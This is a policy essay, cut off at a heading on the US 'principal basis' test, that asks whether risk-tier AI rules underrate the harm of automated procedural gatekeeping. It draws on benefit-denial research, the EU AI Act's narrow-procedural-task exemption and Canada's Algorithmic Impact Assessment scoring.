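# Do Risk-Tier Frameworks Underrate the Harm of Automated Procedural Gatekeeping?

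## What procedural gatekeeping is and why its errors stay hidden

An office that grants benefits, permits or court hearings usually checks the paperwork before it considers the person's case. It checks, for example, whether the form is complete, whether the fee arrived on time, and whether the name matches the register. Procedural gatekeeping is the use of such tests to decide which claims go forward. Clerks have long done this work and in many places still do. Ordinary software does a good deal of it, and some offices have begun to use AI. Laws that regulate AI according to risk often treat these tests as minor. Whether that is right depends on what happens to people who are wrongly turned away, and those people are unusually hard to count.

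An office that receives an application for a disability benefit first gives it a date and a number. A clerk or a program checks for blank fields, a missing signature or an absent medical report, then compares the applicant's name, birth date and income with government registers. If everything agrees, the file goes to the unit that handles disability claims, where an official reads the medical evidence and decides whether the applicant meets the legal definition of disability. An applicant who is rejected at that point normally gets a decision with reasons and can appeal. But if the medical report is missing, or the register spells the surname differently, the office may send the form back before anyone has considered the disability.

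The early steps are procedural checks, which are tests of form, completeness, timing, payment, identity or data match that a claim must pass before, or instead of, a decision on its substance. The merits decision determines whether the person is entitled to what they ask for. A wrongful exclusion occurs when a procedural check stops a valid claim or application, and a wrongful admission occurs when it lets an invalid one through. "Valid" here refers to substance, so a check can apply its rule correctly and still produce a wrongful exclusion if the rule demands a document that an entitled person fails to supply. A late or incomplete claim often has no legal right to succeed, but the person still goes without something the law meant them to have.

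An office can deny many applications at this stage, as American food aid shows. *SNAP Eligibility Enforcement and Program Adoption* (Homonoff, 2024) describes three steps for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP): an application, supporting documents, and an interview with a caseworker. Anyone who does not complete the interview within 30 days is denied, even if they otherwise qualify. In Los Angeles County in 2018–2019, the office approved 43.5% of applications. It denied 33.7% for a missed interview, 8.3% for missing proof of income, and only 6.5% because the applicant was ineligible. Caseworkers ran this process with letters and phone calls, not AI.

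Economists call such outcomes procedural denials. *SNAP Work Requirements, Administrative Burden, and Procedural Denials* (Cook, Cox and East, 2026) defines these as denials due to things like missing paperwork rather than ineligibility. A procedural denial is not always a wrongful exclusion, because some of the people who missed their interviews in Los Angeles would have been found ineligible anyway, though the county's figures cannot show how many.

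A risk tier is a category in a law or policy that groups AI systems by expected harm and sets the duties that apply to them. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, has a high-risk tier with an exemption for narrow procedural tasks. A regulator who relies on complaints and appeals to estimate harm will underestimate any harm that produces few of either.

### How a wrongful exclusion disappears

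Suppose the disability claim above was valid and the office returned it because of the surname. No official decided anything about the disability, so the file contains no finding that a later reviewer could compare with the facts. The entry "no match" is accurate, but it doesn't show whether the claim was valid. Appeal rights usually apply to decisions, and a returned form may not count as one. If it doesn't, no tribunal will review the case either.

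What happens next depends on the applicant, who is unlikely to know what went wrong. She may try again, or she may assume that she filled in the form badly or never qualified, and give up. Meanwhile, the office has quickly closed the case.

Most of this happened in Indiana. *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) reconstructs the system from court documents and earlier accounts. From 2007 the state paid IBM to process claims for food aid, cash assistance and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The system, which was not AI, replaced local caseworkers with call centres, online forms and a computerised task queue. Staff often blamed clients for mistakes on forms and treated the mistakes as refusals to cooperate. The notices that followed never specified the mistake. Unprocessed documents rose from about 11,000 in December 2007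 to nearly 283,000 by early 2009, and one missing document was enough for an application to fail. Call-centre workers who had fallen behind sometimes recommended premature denials to make their work look timely, leaving people to reapply or appeal. A manager who watched only processing times would have mistaken those denials for good performance.

Wrongful admissions leave better evidence than wrongful exclusions. If an invalid claim passes the procedural check, and the merits decision also misses the problem or never takes place, the office pays the claim. The ledger records the date, amount and recipient, so an auditor can compare the payment with tax records years later. A wrongful exclusion leaves no payment to trace, so researchers can find these errors only if someone decides to look for them, for example by reopening a sample of rejected files.

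Officials have little reason to look for these errors. Herd, Hoynes and colleagues (2023), in *Administrative Burdens and Inequality in Policy Implementation*, point out that public organisations often lack direct feedback on the burdens they create, and that officials face more punishment for failure than reward for good results. They cite research on rental aid during the COVID-19 pandemic, in which administrators underestimated how burdensome their programmes were while paying close attention to fraud and the prospect of a federal audit.

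In a hypothetical case, an office receives 100,000 applications, of which 70,000 are valid, and a procedural check wrongly stops 1,400 of the valid ones. The wrongful exclusion rate, meaning wrongful exclusions divided by all valid claims submitted, is 2%. If 60% of the 1,400 people affected refile successfully, 840 get what they were due, but late, and 560 never get it. If 5% of the 1,400 complain, the office sees 70 errors, or 0.1% of valid claims, which is one-twentieth of the true rate.

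In this example, the visible rate is the true rate multiplied by the share of excluded people who complain, and the office knows neither number. A much better check, with a true rate of 0.1%, would produce the same 70 complaints if every excluded person complained. A vaguer rejection letter might halve the complaints, and the office's statistics would show an improvement.

The 840 who were approved on a second attempt are nearly as hard to spot, since their records end in an approval and the first rejection looks like a mistake they made and then fixed. Having to try again also burdens applicants. Homonoff, Lee and Meckel (2026), in *The Financial Consequences of Being Denied Benefit Access*, note that denied SNAP applicants in Los Angeles had to submit every component of the application again. Households in San Francisco that lost food aid at renewal could reapply, but received no benefits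 for the period in between. Caseworkers, not AI, conducted these interviews in both counties.

### Who drops out when procedure gets harder

How much the 560 matter depends partly on how much they needed the benefit. If they barely needed it, a low risk tier looks more reasonable.

Research on administrative burden, the difficulty of dealing with the state, suggests that they often are not. Herd and Moynihan (2025), in *Administrative Burdens in the Social Safety Net*, divide this burden into learning costs (finding out that a programme exists and what it requires), compliance costs (the time and effort of paperwork) and psychological costs (the emotional toll of the encounter). They argue that people with the fewest resources and the greatest needs may struggle most. Herd, Hoynes and colleagues explain that this could be because getting through a demanding procedure takes education, spare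 time, a reliable phone connection, money and health, and people apply for help because they are short of some of these.

Two Medicaid cases give an idea of the scale. Tennessee renewed children's coverage only by mail, with a forty-nine-page form, although poorer families move often and mail gets lost. Almost 250,000 children lost coverage, most of them because the forms came back late, incomplete or not at all. Arkansas required recipients to report their work through an online-only system, and more than 18,000 people lost insurance. One study estimated that 95% of them were still eligible. That percentage is a wrong-rejection share, meaning wrongful exclusions divided by all rejections made by the check. The Tennessee count is larger but harder to interpret, because it does not separate children who still qualified from those who did not. Neither the paper form nor the online reporting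 system was AI.

In *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, the economists Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982) make a serious argument on the other side, that restrictions can leave needy recipients better off. In their model, the government can observe what people earn but not what they are able to earn, so a capable person can work less and pass as needy. In their numerical example, the government deters this by capping a recipient's earnings at 3.6 units, below the 4.375 a needy recipient would have chosen. It can then raise the transfer from 1.25 to 1.575, which leaves the needy recipient better off despite the cap.

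An "ordeal" is the extreme case of the same idea, a condition that burdens applicants and produces nothing useful in itself. Suppose one eligible person would gain 100 units of wellbeing from a benefit and another would gain 10. If the procedure takes 11 units from each, the first person still gains 89 and applies, while the second would lose 1 and doesn't. Nichols and Zeckhauser suggest that the "tedious administrative procedures" of many programmes may sort people in this way.

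Both people in that example are eligible. Without the ordeal their combined gain is 110, and with it 89, so the ordeal pays only if the money it saves does more than 21 units of good somewhere else. In the earnings example the government puts the gain from deterrence into a larger transfer. A procedural check that merely shrinks the caseload has no such compensation built in. (The person who stays away would also be missing from any wrongful exclusion rate, because no check can stop a claim that nobody submitted.)

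The argument also holds only if applying is less of a burden for the people the programme is meant for. In the appendix to their study of disability benefits, Deshpande and Li show that the same kind of model gives the opposite result when applying is harder for people of lower ability, as it would be if the difficulty lay in understanding the form rather than in the time it takes. If the burden of the form in the example above were 105 for the first person and 5 for the second, only the second, who gains 10, would apply.

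In *Who Is Screened Out?*, Deshpande and Li (2019) studied closings of Social Security field offices, where staff help people apply for disability benefits. The closings removed human help and involved no AI. Applications in the surrounding areas fell by 10%, but the number of recipients fell by 16%, with the largest effects among people with moderately severe conditions and little education. If 100 applications had previously led to 50 awards (an invented baseline), there would now be 90 applications and 42 awards. The ten missing applications would have yielded eight awards, a success rate of 80%, compared with 50% for all applications before the closings.

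Other studies partly support the ordeals argument. In *Take-up and Targeting*, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019) ran an experiment on SNAP enrolment. Over nine months, 6% of the control group enrolled, compared with 11% of people who received information and 18% of those who also received help with applying. The people who enrolled because of the information or help received lower benefits and were less sick than the average enrollee in the control group, so the hurdles had been holding back people with less need. However, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo think the results are consistent with needier people facing greater obstacles, in which case the neediest may not have enrolled even when offered help, and they do not conclude that hurdles are harmless.

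The broadest support comes from a conference paper by Rafkin, Solomon and Soltas, published by the American Economic Association. *Self-Targeting in U.S. Transfer Programs* found that, across eight American programmes, recipients had lower consumption and lower lifetime incomes than similar eligible people who did not take part. This is good evidence that, on average, people who stay out need the money less. It is weaker evidence about procedural checks, because non-recipients include many people who never applied, while wrongful exclusion affects people who did. Shepard and Wagner (2025), as summarised by the American Economic Association, likewise found that sicker people were more likely to complete the paperwork for health insurance. But the healthy people who dropped out would have cost much less to insure, so excluding them saved less than the theory assumes.

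Part of the disagreement may come from when the hurdle appears. In Indiana, a year after the switch to IBM's call centres, enrolment had fallen by 15% for food aid, 24% for cash assistance and 4% for Medicaid. Wu and Meyer could separate people who failed to get in from people who dropped out at renewal. After the switch, people who got onto food aid had earlier incomes 8.9% lower than the comparison with unaffected counties would predict, so the less needy had stayed out. Those who left food aid also had lower incomes, by 7.9%, and higher rates of disability, so the needier were dropping out at renewal. Wu and Meyer's explanation is that the least needy are more common among new applicants and the most needy among those renewing. If that holds elsewhere, a procedural check at renewal deserves more suspicion than the same check at first application.

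The theory of ordeals is also hard to use in defense of procedural checks because it concerns burdens that people can weigh and then accept or refuse. An applicant whose surname fails to match a register has no such choice, and she is rejected whether she stood to gain 100 units or 10. Her need can affect the outcome only through her decision to try again, and if the notice doesn't explain the problem, she has to guess whether trying again would help.

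San Francisco came close to testing this kind of arbitrary exclusion. The county assigned SNAP renewal interviews to random days of the month, but all paperwork was due at the end of the month, so some households had four weeks to make up a missed interview and others had a few days. This scheduling rule did not involve AI. Homonoff reports that households with the latest interview dates were 20% less likely to renew than those with the earliest. Homonoff and Somerville (2021) found in *Program Recertification Costs* that households that lost food aid because of a late interview date were as needy as the average participant. Most soon re-enrolled, but a quarter stayed off the programme for more than a year.

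Los Angeles removed an obstacle instead. *Administrative Burden and Procedural Denials* (Giannella, Homonoff and colleagues, 2024) found, in an experiment with 65,000 food aid applicants, that letting people phone in for the interview at a time they chose raised approvals by 6 percentage points. Caseworkers still conducted the interviews, and the eligibility rules did not change. Homonoff and colleagues later linked the applicants to their credit records. By the end of a three-year follow-up, food aid had cut the credit card balances of people approved because of the change by just under $2,000, or 44%, and had lowered the share with an overdue account by 11 percentage points. This suggests that the old procedure had not mainly stopped people with little to gain.

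## The EU AI Act's exemption for narrow procedural tasks

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets strict requirements for AI systems in its high-risk tier. A system that helps decide public benefit claims, visa applications or court cases normally falls in that tier. Article 6(3) exempts some of these systems, including any that perform "a narrow procedural task", and many procedural checks could fit that description. Whether the Act underrates the harm of such checks therefore depends largely on how wide the exemption is.

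The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the most detailed interpretation of the exemption so far. The draft, released for comment on 19 May 2026, is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but providers and regulators have little other guidance.

### How a system reaches the high-risk tier

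The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* sets out the tests as an ordered checklist. The provider (the company or public body that supplies the system under its own name) first checks whether the product is an AI system. If it is, the provider checks what the system is for, then whether Annex III of the Act lists that use, and finally whether Article 6(3) exempts the system. A separate route, through Annex I, covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

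Many procedural checks fall outside the Act because the software that runs them does not count as an AI system. The Act defines an AI system as one that, among other things, "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The Commission points out that not every piece of software or automated decision-making system meets that definition. Recital 12, one of the numbered explanations that precede the Act's articles, excludes systems that run on rules "defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". A program that returns a disability claim because the surname box is blank follows a rule that a programmer wrote and infers nothing, so Annex III and the exemption never apply, however many valid claims the program stops. Indiana's computerised task queue would probably have fallen outside the Act for the same reason.

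An office doesn't need AI to detect a blank box on a form. It is more likely to use AI to tell whether a blurred photograph shows the medical report it asked for, or whether two spellings of a surname belong to the same person. Article 6(3) matters for checks like these, in which the software can misjudge a valid document.

Annex III covers eight areas, among them education, employment, essential services, migration and justice. Within each area it lists particular uses, and the list is exhaustive. The relevant entries for benefits offices, consulates and courts are these:

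- evaluating whether people are eligible for essential public benefits and services, or granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming them;
- helping authorities examine applications for asylum, visas and residence permits;
- helping courts research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts.

The Commission reads the benefits entry as covering denials, although the entry does not mention them. An AI system that denies a claim for missing paperwork therefore falls within a high-risk use before any exemption is considered. Adding a human supervisor does not change this, because classification depends on what the provider intends the system to do.

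The Commission also says benefits belong on the list because a badly built system might wrongly find someone ineligible, single them out for inspection or push them down the queue, and people who apply for such benefits typically depend on them. Wrongful exclusion causes much the same harms.

### The four conditions

The European Commission's *Article 6* gives the official wording. A system with a use from Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The provider gets the exemption if it intends the system to do any one of the following:

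- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of a human activity that is already complete;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- perform a preparatory task for an assessment that Annex III covers.

Recital 53's examples of narrow procedural tasks are turning unstructured data into structured data, sorting incoming documents into categories and detecting duplicates. Its examples of preparatory tasks include indexing, searching and linking files. The Commission adds that a preparatory task comes before the assessment, while a narrow procedural task can also take place during it. Ranking documents, or labelling them "useful" and "less useful", involves a value judgement, so a system that does either does not qualify as procedural.

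Under paragraph 88 of the draft, a provider whose system meets any one of the conditions may treat it as posing no significant risk "despite the fact that certain risks might remain", and nobody separately assesses how large those risks are. However, the Commission wants the conditions read narrowly, because they limit rules that protect fundamental rights, and in light of the requirement that the system not materially influence the outcome. The exemption therefore depends on the kind of task, and consequences are considered only to help decide which tasks qualify.

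Even that guide fits procedural checks poorly. Under Recital 53, a system has no material influence if it has no impact on "the substance, and thereby the outcome, of decision-making". This assumes that an error affects the outcome through the substance. A procedural check can end a claim before anyone considers the substance, and if the applicant then gives up, there is no decision for the check to have influenced. A court might well reject such a literal reading, given the instruction to read the exemption narrowly, but a provider could adopt it in good faith.

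The Act sets one absolute bar to the exemption, which is that an Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or economic situation. According to the Commission, it must involve some prediction, assessment or judgement, and simply classifying people by age, sex or height need not count. The bar would therefore cover a tool that predicts from an applicant's history whether she has lied about her income, but it would not cover a tool that looks for her signature or most other procedural checks.

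### What an exempted provider escapes

An exemption removes the duties that Chapter III of the Act places on the provider and on the deployer, the office that uses the system. The provider no longer has to manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of its data, keep detailed technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, or meet standards of accuracy and robustness. It also no longer needs a formal conformity assessment before launch. The deployer no longer has to assign trained people to oversee the system, and a public office no longer has to assess the effect on fundamental rights beforehand. People also lose their right to an explanation of the decision, and the duty to tell them about the system no longer applies, because both depend on the high-risk classification.

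Two of these losses, logging and accuracy testing, matter especially for wrongful exclusions. Logs would help an auditor find the files that a check had stopped. Accuracy testing might reveal how many of those files were valid, although a provider could test only whether its system correctly spots missing pages, without checking what happened to the applicants. An exempted provider does not have to test accuracy at all.

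A provider that relies on the exemption must still write down its assessment before the system goes on the market or into service, and must register the system in an EU database. The Commission expects the assessment to cover the system's intended purpose, why the system falls under Annex III, which condition of Article 6(3) applies and why, and why the system does no profiling, but it does not ask for an error rate.

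National regulators, which the Act calls market surveillance authorities, can evaluate a system to check its provider's classification. They can order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules or take other corrective action, and can fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid those rules. A provider that passes off a benefit-scoring tool as a filing aid therefore risks corrective orders and a fine. These powers are less useful against a completeness check that does what its provider documented. Under Article 80, an authority acts when it has sufficient reason to think that the classification is wrong, and a correctly classified check can still stop many valid claims.

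### What the Commission would exempt

The draft's closest example to the disability claim, in its discussion of narrow procedural tasks, is an AI system that detects incomplete forms and flags them "to initiate their return to the applicant". The Commission thinks this "could" count as a narrow procedural task. It presents the scenario as similar to the preceding example about visa files, so it may not have had benefits in mind. Its exempt examples for benefits include chatbots, summaries and translation, but no completeness check. But the wording doesn't limit the incomplete-forms example to visas, and a supplier of benefits software would naturally rely on it.

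The European Commission goes into more detail on migration. It exempts an AI system that checks whether a visa application is complete and correctly formatted, as long as the system performs only technical operations, does not interpret or assess the content, and does not determine which procedure applies. It also exempts a system that checks visa and travel authorisation files for required fields and documents, provided the system does not produce any "risk score, flag or triage of individuals". Taken literally, that condition is hard to reconcile with the incomplete-forms example, where the system's only function is to flag. Presumably the Commission means flags on people, not on forms. But a consulate with a list of incomplete forms also has a list of people whose applications are on hold.

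According to the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, AI systems that verify the payment of court fees, verify powers of attorney or process electronic signatures fall outside the high-risk use altogether. The Commission regards these as ancillary administrative activities that do not affect how courts decide individual cases. A provider that relies on an exemption must write an assessment under Article 6(3) and register its system, but a provider of one of these systems need do neither. Suppose a claimant pays on time, the software fails to link the payment to the case, and the registry rejects the claim. On the Commission's reasoning, the check is still ancillary because no judge has decided anything.

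It is less clear when the exemption covers checks on whether a case is admissible. The Commission would exempt a system that sorts incoming claims by type, such as contract disputes and inheritance cases. The system loses the exemption if it also recommends whether claims are admissible, even if court staff review the recommendations, "unless only technical checks" are involved. The page does not define "technical", but it suggests that a tool for assigning cases to judges might need a different classification if it also assessed whether the court had jurisdiction. A lack of jurisdiction and an unpaid fee can both end a case before a decision on the merits, but anyone with access to the accounts can see whether a fee has been paid, while assessing jurisdiction usually takes some legal judgement. The Commission seems to base its distinction on whether a check requires that judgement.

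### What it would treat as high-risk

The rule on flags is stricter for benefits offices. The European Commission's *Essential Services* describes an AI system that checks benefit applications for irregularities, inaccuracies or signs of fraud and flags some for investigation. The Commission classifies this system as high-risk, even though a human case handler examines every flagged application, because a flag determines whether an application faces "further scrutiny, delay, suspension or potential refusal".

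The Commission also classes a system as high-risk if it assesses and ranks applications for income support when an office has limited capacity, partly because the system affects when people receive the benefit. The Commission therefore accepts that delay alone can matter to someone waiting for money.

The Act does not classify all identity and data checks the same way. An AI system that compares a traveller's face with the photograph in their passport chip falls outside the biometric entry in Annex III, because it confirms one claimed identity rather than searching for a match among many people. A system that looks for signs of forgery in a document is high-risk if it is part of deciding whether someone is eligible for a visa. A system that checks a benefit application against outside databases and then produces a decision on eligibility is also high-risk. In private health insurance, a system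 that checks a claimant's details against databases may fall outside the insurance entry, which covers risk assessment and pricing but not claims handling.

An AI system that handles the mismatched surname in the disability claim could fall inside or outside the exemption. If it only flags the mismatch and returns the form, its provider can call this a narrow procedural task. If the mismatch contributes to a finding that the applicant does not qualify, the system is high-risk. The applicant goes without her benefit in both cases, but in the second she is more likely to get a decision she can appeal.

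### Whether the examples fit together

A returned form also causes delay. If delay is a reason to classify fraud flags as high-risk, it should also count against exempting completeness flags, but the Commission doesn't mention delay in its incomplete-forms example.

A fraud flag does differ from a completeness flag, because it concerns whether the claim is true rather than whether the paperwork is in order. This distinction fits the emphasis on substance in Recital 53, but it is only part of the Commission's reasoning about benefit flags. The Commission notes that the system forms part of evaluating eligibility, but its explanation focuses on what happens to the application afterwards. The system in that example also looks for "inaccuracies", which could easily include a misspelt name or a missing income figure.

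A better defence is that applicants can see and correct a blank field, unlike a fraud score, which is hidden from them and may rest on patterns that count against people like them. On this view, a returned form is more like a reminder than an accusation. That is fair if the notice names the missing item, the applicant has time to respond and the office keeps the original filing date. Indiana's system, which was not AI, sent notices that did not name the missing item. The exemption requires none of these safeguards.

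The tiers could place stricter requirements on the less harmful of two systems. Suppose an office has two AI systems, each of which stops 1,000 valid claims a year. The fraud system sends its 1,000 to case handlers, who clear 950 within two weeks and wrongly refuse 50. The completeness system returns its 1,000 forms by post. If 60% of those applicants refile successfully, as in the hypothetical office described earlier, 400 people never get the benefit. That is eight times as many as with the fraud system, yet the completeness system is the one that may be exempt. These figures are invented, and the fraud system might do more harm in a real office, but the provider can classify both systems without knowing any of the real figures.

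The Commission exempts AI systems that summarise medical reports for a case handler or answer the handler's factual questions about an applicant, and in both examples it relies on the handler to review the information before deciding. It attaches no such condition to systems that return incomplete forms. A handler who has the medical report may notice a bad summary, but she may never see a form that the system wrongly sent back.

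The examples would be easier to reconcile if the exemption covered only systems that ask for more information, not systems that can end a claim. This reading has some support, since the incomplete-forms example is about returning a form for correction, denial belongs to the high-risk use for benefits, and the Commission wants the conditions read narrowly. An office also could not easily get around the limit by buying a tool for returning forms and setting it to reject them. If that changed the tool's intended purpose and made it high-risk, the office could become subject to the provider's duties. However, the draft's examples do not draw this line, and drawing it would still not protect a person who gives up after receiving a vague request for more information.

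### Systems made of several parts

Paragraph 75 of the draft is meant to stop providers from avoiding the high-risk tier by splitting a benefits system into small procedural pieces. If several AI systems form part of a larger one, and together they materially influence a decision about an individual, the Commission treats them as a single system. Under paragraph 90, a component that performs a narrow procedural task loses its Article 6(3) exemption if it belongs to such a combination. The rule also covers agentic systems, in which AI programs carry out linked actions. An office that lets AI agents handle a claim from the completeness check to the draft decision could not claim an exemption for the completeness check.

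An AI system and ordinary software can be high-risk in combination even if neither is high-risk by itself. In one of the Commission's migration examples, an AI system works out how often travellers on particular routes overstay, and a rules engine that is not AI uses the results to flag named travellers.

Under paragraph 76, however, a strictly procedural function linked to a high-risk system can keep its exemption if it is separable from that system and does not structure or contribute to outputs that materially influence the examination of a case.

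A benefits office might put an AI completeness check in front of an AI system that assesses eligibility. If the check extracts income figures from the form and passes them on, it feeds the assessment and the whole arrangement is high-risk. If it only lets complete forms through and returns the others, the provider has a decent argument, with a paragraph of the draft to cite, that the check is separable, because the returned forms never reach the examination and the check cannot have influenced how anyone examined them. A regulator could answer that the two systems together determine whether a claim gets examined at all, and that paragraph 75 of the draft exists to stop providers from dividing up a process in this way.

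### How the exemption entered the Act

The exemption was added after the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. The proposal treated every AI system with a use listed in Annex III as high-risk. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) recounts how the Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the Parliament sought to narrow this. In December 2022 the Council wanted to exclude systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. In June 2023 the Parliament proposed that a system should count as high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm. A provider who thought its system posed no such risk would have had to notify the authorities, who would have had three months to object. The final text has the four conditions and the bar on profiling, but it does not require the provider to notify the authorities and wait.

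In September 2023, during the negotiations, Amnesty International and more than a hundred other organisations issued a joint statement that called the change a dangerous loophole and asked for a return to the 2021 wording. They mainly complained that developers would decide for themselves whether their systems were high-risk, and would have an obvious incentive to decide that they were not. They also expected legal uncertainty and uneven enforcement across the EU.

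This criticism is strongest when providers are not fully honest. But for procedural checks, even an honest provider who follows the Commission's examples can reach the same result. Under the Parliament's notification procedure, an authority would have reviewed each case, but if it applied the same four conditions, it would often have agreed with the provider.

Defenders of the exemption appeal to proportionality. Under the 2021 wording, a tool that files scanned visa documents into folders could have carried the same duties as one that assesses the application. Those duties would have cost money and done little for applicants. They might also have led some offices to keep checking forms by hand, and an applicant is better off learning immediately that a page is missing than finding out after six weeks.

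Another argument is that the Act's high-risk requirements are meant to address dangers specific to AI, which the 2026 amendment lists as bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency. A harsh deadline or a badly written letter does the same damage whether it comes from a clerk or an AI system. The evidence in the previous section supports this, since it concerns procedures run by clerks and ordinary software. If the harm comes from the procedure, the remedy may belong in benefits law.

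Proportionality is a convincing reason to exempt the filing tool, because an official still reads the file and can put a misplaced document back. It is a much weaker reason to exempt a system that returns forms, which can keep the claim from reaching an official at all. A test of whether a system can delay or prevent the merits decision would separate the two. The argument about the Act's purpose is stronger, but it does not cover a system that misreads a valid medical report as missing, which is the kind of AI error the accuracy requirements are supposed to catch.

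### The 2026 amendment and the unfinished guidelines

In November 2025 the Commission proposed ending the registration of exempted systems, as part of a wider simplification of EU digital law. The EU's data protection authorities advised against this in January 2026, warning that providers would be more tempted to claim the exemption without good reason. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) kept registration, on the grounds that it remained crucial for market surveillance and public accountability, but shortened the entry.

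The amendment removes two items that the 2024 text required providers to submit: a short summary of the grounds for treating the system as not high-risk, and a list of the member states where it was available. These cuts are small, but they make things harder for anyone outside the regulator. A welfare charity could still learn from the database that the supplier of a completeness check relies on the procedural condition, but not the supplier's reasons or the countries in which it operates. Entries for migration systems go into a section that the public cannot see. The provider keeps the full assessment, which national authorities can request.

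The amendment could also help to uncover wrongful exclusions. It now allows providers and deployers of systems outside the high-risk tier to process sensitive personal data, under strict safeguards, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain kinds of bias, though it expressly does not require them to look for it. An office might be able to use this permission to find out whether a completeness check stops valid claims more often for one ethnic group than for another.

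The amendment moved the high-risk duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The delay also covers the classification rules, so the exemption has no enforcement record yet. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The guidelines are also late. The Act required the Commission to issue them by 2 February 2026, as the digital rights group Access Now noted in its consultation submission. The Commission published only a draft, in May, and took comments until 23 July. In early September the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* still presented the text as a draft awaiting formal adoption. The compliance company Secure Privacy reports in its guide, *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, that the Commission has said it will adopt the final version by the end of 2026. The examples, including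 the one about incomplete forms, could therefore still change or disappear.

The Commission can also change the exemption itself without a new law. Under Article 6(7), it must delete a condition if there is concrete and reliable evidence that this is necessary to maintain the Act's level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. For procedural checks, that evidence would have to include figures on wrongful exclusions, and exempted providers have no duty to collect those figures.

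## Canada's impact scores and the US tests for high-impact AI

The EU exempts particular kinds of task from its high-risk tier. Canada's federal government instead scores each system on the harm it might do, and the US government considers how heavily a decision rests on the AI's output. A procedural check could rank as serious under either approach, since neither classes paperwork as minor by default. But in both countries the agency that runs the check also classifies it, and the agency can choose a low tier without finding out how many valid claims the check stops.

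### How Canada scores a system

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to federal departments since April 2019. According to GCWiki's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, the directive is meant to keep automated decisions compatible with the core principles of administrative law, such as transparency and procedural fairness. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a notice issued after the directive's third review, adds protection from harm.

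The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* aims to govern how the government treats people, whatever technology it uses, so its scope is wide. It defines an automated decision system as "any technology that either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers", including rules-based systems. A simple program that returns a claim because a box was left blank can therefore fall under Canada's directive, though not under the EU's law. Returning a form may not count as an administrative decision, but the directive also covers "a related assessment about a client", and a finding that a client's file is incomplete looks like one.

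The department works out the tier with an online questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The current version, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points in total:

- the data the system uses: 55 points
- its impact on people and the environment: 52
- the project and the reasons for automating: 22
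- the system's capabilities and who is accountable for it: 17
- the algorithm: 15
- the type of decision: 8

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover consultation and safeguards. If a department earns at least 62 of those points (80%), its risk score drops by 15%; otherwise the score doesn't change. The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the level. For example, a system with 48 risk points scores 28% and belongs in Level II. If its department qualifies for the reduction, the score falls to 40.8 points, or 24%, and the system moves to Level I.

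The table combines the current score bands with duties from the directive's 2023 text. The Treasury Board is the cabinet committee that oversees federal administration, and a deputy head is a department's top civil servant.

| Level | Score | Typical effects of the decision | Who makes the final decision | Approval before launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | reversible and brief | the system may | none |
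| II | 26–50% | likely reversible and short-term | the system may | none |
| III | 51–75% | difficult to reverse and ongoing | a person must | deputy head |
| IV | 76–100% | irreversible and perpetual | a person must | Treasury Board |

In the 2023 text of the directive, Level I required no peer review and no notice to clients that a system was involved, and the department only had to publish a general explanation of common results. Level II added a notice and a review by at least one qualified expert. At Levels III and IV, when the department denied someone a benefit, it had to include an explanation with the decision. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has since amended the directive, but peer review and human involvement still increase with the level.

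At every level, the department has to test the system, monitor its outcomes, tell people how they can challenge a decision, and publish the assessment. A Level I check in Canada therefore comes with more obligations than an exempt one in the EU.

### What the score leaves out

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gives 30 risk points and 29 points for safeguards to a machine-learning tool for managing the workload in Employment Insurance, Canada's unemployment benefit. On the current scale, 30 points is 18%. The score put the tool in Level I, which requires no peer review. The department reported that officers go ahead with a recalculation if a client asks about the file. This helps only people who suspect that something is wrong, and at Level I the department doesn't have to tell them that a model was involved.

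The impact questions cover rights, equality, dignity, privacy, health and economic interests. They also cover whether a decision is reversible, how long its effects last, and how the system performs for different groups of clients. A department that took wrongful exclusions seriously could raise its impact score under several of these headings. But the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's list of topics does not include the number of valid claims a system rejects, or people who never return after a rejection.

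The rule for unknown answers makes this worse, because a department that doesn't know the answer to a question must select the option with the lowest score. A department that has never followed up on its returned forms can therefore get the same score as one that followed up and found no lasting harm, and it might get a lower score than one that found a problem.

The weighting also limits how much harm can raise the score. A system with all 52 impact points and no others would score 31%, which is Level II, where a machine may make the final decision. It would need roughly 34 more points from the other sections to reach Level III. This example is extreme, since almost any benefits system uses personal information and gets points for it. But a simple check will still tend to score lower than a complicated model that does the same damage, because the algorithm section adds points for systems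 that are hard to explain or that keep learning.

World Privacy Forum (2024) points out that Canada's process relies on self-assessment, like similar tools from Dubai and Ghana. Self-assessment has the advantage that the department knows its own procedures better than an outsider would. But the department completes the questionnaire at the start of design and again before launch, both times before the system has turned anyone away. It must then review its answers on a schedule. Those reviews would be a good time to add figures on wrongful exclusions, if someone had been collecting them.

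### The American "principal basis" test

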